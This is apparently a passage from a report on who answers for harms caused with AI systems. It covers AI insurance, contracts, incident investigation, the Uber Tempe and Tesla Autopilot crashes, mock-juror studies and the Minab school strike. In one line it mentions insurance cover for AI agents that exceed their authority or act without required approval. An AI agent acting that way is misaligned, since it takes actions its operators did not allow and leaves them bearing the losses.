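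New policies fill some of these gaps. Munich Re, a reinsurer, offers up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that Cowbell plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized US businesses from 1 January 2027. The policy would apply when AI agents exceed their authority or act without required approval, and could cover discrimination and injury as well as the business's own costs.

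Insurers have published little about the oversight they require in return for cover. National Law Review's *Client Alert* mentions special conditions and new questions for applicants. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often price AI policies by running simulations to see how often the system goes wrong, which works as a kind of audit. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* expects some policies to exclude losses from breaches of AI governance policies. Under such an exclusion, a company that promises to review every decision and then doesn't could lose its cover. The term "required approval" in Cowbell's policy will presumably have a clear meaning only if the business has written down which actions need approval.

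Suppliers can be more explicit than insurers. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has required human oversight of high-impact decisions about people, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* describes this as a human in the loop who can review and change the model's recommendations in high-risk health, legal and financial uses. A tired approver can meet the requirement while adding little safety. If the deployer ignores the requirement, the supplier has another defence against any claim.

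### When one fault produces thousands of claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. If 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance every year of a $1 million loss from their AI systems, they will average 100 losses a year, costing $100 million in total. If the losses are independent, nearly every year will bring between 70 and 130 of them, and an insurer that collects $130 million in annual premiums can almost always pay.

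Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and each loss comes from a fault in that model. The insurer still pays an average of $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It would need about 77 years of premiums to cover one bad year, which could come before it has collected them.

Real losses fall between these extremes, because businesses use different models in different ways. Still, according to aicentral, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but feared an upstream failure that triggered thousands of claims at once. Some insurers therefore exclude AI failures that harm many customers at once, which leaves the deployer without cover when its supplier is least able to pay. If each of the 10,000 businesses paid $200,000 a year for the model,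 even their capped claims would total $2 billion, a full year of the provider's income from them.

The largest developers can't buy enough cover either. The head of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, told Hindustan Times that policies worth billions of dollars don't exist for these liabilities. Some people in the industry want the US government to back insurance for these losses, as it did for terrorism insurance in 2002 after private insurers withdrew. That would keep cover available, but developers would have less reason to prevent a disaster that taxpayers would pay for, unless the government charged each developer for the guarantee according to its risk.

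### Matching the money to who answers

If an organisation makes its approvers answerable for each decision, it should still pay for their mistakes and ensure that its insurer can't recover the money from them. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a British lorry driver carelessly injured a colleague. The employer's insurer compensated the colleague and then sued the driver in the employer's name, and the House of Lords ruled that the driver had to pay. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct, but an approver is safer if the policy waives them in writing. The organisation's contract should also require the provider to supply the records that approvers need to check a recommendation.

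A monitoring team depends on prompt warnings from the provider, so the contract can divide the loss by how long each party took to act. Suppose a fault runs for six hours and does the same harm in each. The provider knew about it from the start but took four hours to warn the deployer, whose team then needed two hours to stop the system. The provider would pay two-thirds of the loss and the deployer one-third. This gives both a reason to act quickly, and they can use the logs to settle most disputes over the split. The arrangement works only if the contract also requires the provider to record when it learned of a fault.

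Aggregate responsibility needs the most preparation, because the organisation promises to pay people who might have no legal claim. Liability insurance usually covers only what the insured legally owes, and many policies forbid the insured to pay or admit liability without the insurer's consent. A court may also refuse to make anyone else contribute to a voluntary payment. The organisation should therefore agree the promise with its insurer and provider before publishing it, negotiate a higher cap on the provider's liability for faults in the model, and hold a reserve for the remaining losses. The senior owner should check whether the directors' and officers' policy excludes AI, because an exclusion could leave them personally answerable for the system without insurance.

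## Working out who answers after a harm

Contracts and insurance can settle in advance who pays for a type of loss. After a harm, someone still has to find out what happened and who could have prevented it, which can take years. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with her husband and daughter in less than two weeks. Federal investigators published their findings 20 months after the crash, and the criminal case against the car's safety driver ended in July 2023. If the family's compensation had depended on that case, they would have waited more than five years.

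### Pay before anyone settles the blame

The organisation that used the system should pay the injured person's urgent costs before arguing with its staff and suppliers about who is responsible. It can do this without admitting fault, and can deduct the payment from any later award. It shouldn't require the person to give up a claim or keep quiet in return for this first payment, because an early settlement with a silence clause can also end the search for the cause.

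Some public funds already compensate people without assigning blame. Martin Hilbert, a communication researcher, points out in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that roughly 60% of awards from the US vaccine injury fund are settlements, which the government agrees to without concluding that a vaccine caused the injury. He suggests such funds as a model for harm by AI. However, they will sometimes pay for injuries that had another cause. Payment also doesn't establish who made a mistake, so an organisation that pays quickly still needs to investigate.

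### Keep the records and rebuild the sequence

The investigator's most urgent job is to copy the evidence before an update or a routine deletion destroys it. The evidence includes the logs of the decision and exactly what the approver saw on the screen. *AI liability: A framework for health systems*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, adds any signs of uncertainty the program displayed, since without them neither an internal review nor a court can work out the cause. The investigator also needs the staffing rota, the productivity targets and the messages in which managers discussed them. Some records will belong to the provider, so the investigator should send it a written request on the first day. Somebody whose conduct isn't in question should keep the copies.

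The investigator then works backwards from the harm, recording what happened at each step and what each person could see at the time. The record also has to include things that didn't happen, such as an alarm that didn't sound. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends that organisations write down before deployment who owns each task, from validation to incident response. The investigator can compare that plan with events. If the organisation has no such plan, the senior owner has to explain why.

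### Four questions about each person, and one about their conditions

For each person in the sequence, the investigator asks:

1. Could they have known that something was wrong?
2. Did they have time to act?
3. Did they have the authority to act?
4. Would acting have changed the outcome?

The investigator then asks who chose those conditions. If a reviewer had 20 seconds for a file that needs 10 minutes, the investigator asks the same four questions about the manager who set the workload.

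These questions resemble the conditions for moral responsibility that Porter and colleagues propose. People can reasonably be required to explain their actions if they helped cause a harm, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could have foreseen the consequences. They deserve blame only if they also failed in a duty or took less care than others could expect of them. An approver who studied a misleading file and made a reasonable mistake should therefore explain the decision but does not deserve blame.

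The fourth question needs care when several safeguards fail together. Suppose three reviewers decide by majority and all sign without reading. Each can truthfully say that one refusal would have changed nothing, but it would be absurd to excuse all three. Under the causation test that Porter and colleagues use, none of them is excused, because each signature belonged to a set that was enough to produce the decision.

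Investigators also know the outcome, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975. As a precaution, investigators can mix the file into the ordinary work of ten competent colleagues, with the same time limit and no warning. If all ten approve it, the investigators can be 95% confident that no more than about 26% of such colleagues would have caught the error, and blaming the approver would be hard to justify. If eight of the ten reject it, the approver has more to explain.

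### What two frameworks add

The four questions work only if the investigator asks them about the right people and the right acts. Porter and colleagues illustrate the choice of acts with an imagined crewless cargo ship, steered remotely from the shore, that loses its connection just as the operator sees a collision coming. The ship switches to its own navigation system, but salt covers its cameras, the system can't classify the vessel ahead, and several sailors die. The operator couldn't have steered the ship, so the failure to change course wasn't their omission. But perhaps they could have radioed a warning to the other crew, and not doing so is a separate omission to be assessed separately. An investigator who asked only whether the operator was "responsible for the collision" would probably have missed that omission.

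Porter and colleagues also give four tests for a role's duties, which help in judging the conditions someone worked under. Each duty should be clear, suited to the situation, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. An engineer who must both deliver on time and guarantee safety may fail at one because of the other, and whoever assigned both duties should answer for the conflict.

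In their example, a lawyer might sue over the dirty cameras because they are much easier to prove than a fault in the navigation system. This makes sense for the families, but an investigator who looked only at the cameras would leave the navigation system unrepaired.

Hilbert divides the human choices behind a machine learning system into five layers, which helps identify who made each choice. The table applies these layers to an insurer whose program wrongly ended a patient's care.

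| Layer | Choice | Question for the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the program optimises | Did it predict how long past patients stayed, or how much care they needed? |
| 1. Training | Data and corrections | Did the data include enough patients like this one? |
| 2. Deployment | Purpose, users and safeguards | Who let a projection end someone's care? |
| 3. Use | Instructions in this case | What did the reviewer ask, read and sign? |
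| 4. Duty of care afterwards | Watching for harm and responding | Who saw successful appeals and did nothing? |

The first layer is the easiest to forget because the choice may be years old. Hilbert's example is one of a type of program that US health systems applied to about 200 million people a year. Its designers used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, and the program underestimated how ill Black patients were, which a doctor reading one patient's score couldn't have seen.

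Hilbert grades people's responsibility by how specifically they intended the output, and otherwise by what they knew or should have known. Hardly anyone intends a wrongful refusal, so his grading mostly depends in practice on foresight, as it does in negligence law. Intention is also hard to apply to omissions, since a manager who never thought about testing didn't intend to skip it. Porter and colleagues handle this better by treating omissions as separate occurrences. Hilbert has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, which is relevant to his argument that courts already have most of what they need to hold companies liable.

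### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe crash

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops its title term from several well-known accidents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, in the wording quoted by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. *This morning's Observer column* lists the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant among Elish's examples. In 1979 a valve there stuck open, while a control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation partly because their instruments were misleading.

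The four questions test whether an operator is in a moral crumple zone. An operator is in one if others blame them for a harm although they couldn't have known about it, had no time or authority to act, or couldn't have changed the result. The Three Mile Island operators have a good case that they couldn't have known.

The Tempe driver, Rafaela Vasquez, has a weaker claim. She was streaming a television show on her phone, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Accountability*. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. A prosecutor had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber.

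The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its report in November 2019. It gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also found serious failings at Uber. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software kept changing how it classified her. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had also added a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid braking for false alarms. During that delay, the car travelled about 60 feet without warning the driver.

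When Uber's own system was driving, Uber disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had recordings of its drivers but rarely checked them.

| | Could they have known? | Time | Authority | Would acting have changed the outcome? |
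|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Yes, by watching the road | Probably enough | Yes | Probably |
| Engineers who designed the braking | Yes, because people cross roads everywhere | Months | Partly | Very likely |
| Managers who removed the second person | Yes, because lapses of attention were a known danger | Months | Yes | Possibly |

Porter and colleagues use the case as an example of a *liability sink*, a person who absorbs the legal liability for a failure that others helped to cause. They also accept that the driver was negligent. Long, uneventful shifts make anyone's attention drift, which counts in a driver's favour, but choosing to watch a show goes beyond that. It was unjust that only she faced prosecution in Tempe, but that doesn't mean she deserved no blame.

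The best argument against using Elish's term "crumple zone" too freely is that once people know it, any operator can claim to be one. But blame isn't a fixed quantity, so finding that Uber's managers behaved badly doesn't make the driver's conduct any better. An organisation that never blames operators also gives careful ones a reason to feel foolish.

### Dividing fault over a Tesla crash

Shares of legal fault, unlike shares of blame, have to add up to 100%. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

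In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v Tesla* assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish the defendant. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

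Tesla has appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least cap punitive damages at three times the compensation, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending on its page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

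Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But a party's share of the fault for a crash depends on how its conduct compares with everyone else's, while punishment depends on how bad its own conduct was. A company could be a third at fault through honest error or through knowing indifference. The foundation also claims that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which would be a good reason to reverse the award if the appeals court agrees.

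The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's third of about $129 million. In Florida, each party generally pays only its own share, so the victims could seek the other $86 million only from McGee, who had settled with them separately. That is far more than most drivers could pay. An organisation that wants injured people to receive the full amount should therefore pay all of it, then try to recover the operator's or supplier's share.

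### Doctors who disagree with the program

Porter and colleagues think doctors are especially likely to become liability sinks, because hospitals rely on them as the last safeguard after a long series of choices by other people. They cite a study that advises hospitals to use only tools that present information, without recommending a treatment, until lawmakers revise product liability for AI. That would make the doctor's judgment more independent, but it wouldn't help if the information were wrong.

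In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as mock jurors and judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants learned that the radiologist had worked without AI, some that an AI system had also missed the problem, and others that the system had found it.

| Sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
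| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants had much less sympathy for the radiologist after they rejected a correct AI warning, but making the same mistake as the AI gave the radiologist little or no protection from blame. Participants were generally more lenient when they also learned how often the AI was wrong.

Lawsuits give a skewed view of how radiologists' disagreements with a program turn out. If half of the program's warnings are false alarms, a radiologist who rejects them will be right half the time, but patients sue only when the radiologist was wrong. A radiologist who fears being sued will start accepting doubtful warnings, which leads to more needless scans and a weaker check on the program. So an investigator should find out how often the warnings were correct before treating a disagreement as evidence of carelessness.

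An earlier experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues in 2021 found a similar pressure in treatment decisions. About 2,000 American adults judged doctors whose patients had come to harm. When the program recommended standard care, participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care offered doctors no comparable protection.

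All these participants read short stories alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, so the gaps could be larger or smaller in court.

### When the human and the machine both err

When an approver is blamed for a harm, usually the program made a mistake and the approver failed to stop it. Edmond Awad and colleagues studied this combination in online experiments published in 2020. Participants read about crashes that killed a pedestrian, in cars where either a human or a machine drove and the other could step in. If only one made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, but if both did, they blamed the human more than the machine.

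The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too easy on faulty automation. But Peng Liu and Yong Du reported in 2022 that people tended to judge the automation and its makers more harshly than human drivers. The two results come from different scenarios and questions, so an organisation cannot use either to predict whom the public will blame for a particular harm. An investigator can still guard against the pattern Awad found by examining the program's error, and the decisions behind it, before interviewing the approver.

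### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Most of what is publicly known comes from unnamed officials involved in a Pentagon investigation. Members of Congress asked for the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

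The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Commercial satellite images show separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

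The military used Maven, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps to select targets. The officials told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that staff had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes, and that the school was among the targets recommended for the first day. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike, according to The Next Web.

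The people and companies involved disagree about what went wrong:

- **Staff and Palantir.** Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.
- **Humans and AI.** Former military officials quoted by Military Times blame humans for supplying stale data. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command that carried out the strike, says humans kept the final authority over targets, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports.
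- **The United Nations and the US government.** A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, but knowing that a person made the decision isn't enough to establish whether they saw a recent image of the site or had time to look for one.

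After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This shows that such a check was possible, but not that Palantir had promised one. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier fault, partly because companies might otherwise avoid making them.

Speed alone is a poor excuse for the people who planned the campaign. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but staff had chosen many of them beforehand. Checking current images of 1,000 sites for half an hour each would take 500 hours, which about 63 people could do in one eight-hour shift. Qualified analysts may have been scarce, but the Pentagon had also cut its civilian-protection teams by roughly 90%, and the team at Cooper's command had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. The officials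 don't know whether a review would have revealed the mistake.

The answers to a few factual questions would do most to settle who should answer for the strike.

| Fact to establish | Who would have more to answer for |
|---|---|
| The approver had recent images and enough time, and didn't look | The approver |
| Commanders or political leaders knew that the deadline left no time for checks | Those leaders |
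| Senior officials ignored warnings about cutting the civilian-protection teams | Those officials |
| An agency knew that analysts' notes weren't reaching the targeting database | The agency |
| Palantir's training, staff or sales material led users to expect warnings about old data | Palantir |
| The software hid the age of the data or presented the site with unjustified confidence | Palantir, and whoever accepted the software for use |

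More than one of these could be true. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. If so, the investigators need the training records as well as the contract. Delay makes such evidence harder to recover. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military put off an intelligence review connected to the strike.

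### When to change who answers

One missed error is weak evidence that an organisation needs a different structure, since an approver who catches 90% of errors still misses one in ten. The organisation should first find out whether the miss was typical, for example by running the test on ten colleagues.

If most other reviewers also approve the file, replacing the approver will achieve little, but more time or better evidence may solve the problem. If the error shows up only across many decisions, a monitoring team should answer for catching it. If the harm happens too fast for either the approver or the team to stop it, the organisation should answer for whatever gets past its automatic limits. It should also stop naming the approver as the accountable person, because the investigation has shown that approval doesn't work there.

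When a harm is grave and permanent, and a human could have prevented it with information the program lacked, a person must go back to reviewing such decisions before they take effect. An analyst, for example, can look at last month's image of a building. The organisation can't send that person more cases than they can read.

While the cause of a serious harm is unknown, the organisation should suspend the system or temporarily restore human review, and set a date to reconsider that measure. If it sets no date, the emergency measure can become permanent without anyone testing whether it works.

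Uber stopped its road tests after the Tempe crash and resumed them in Pittsburgh that December. It put two employees in the front of each car, monitored their attention as they drove, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.
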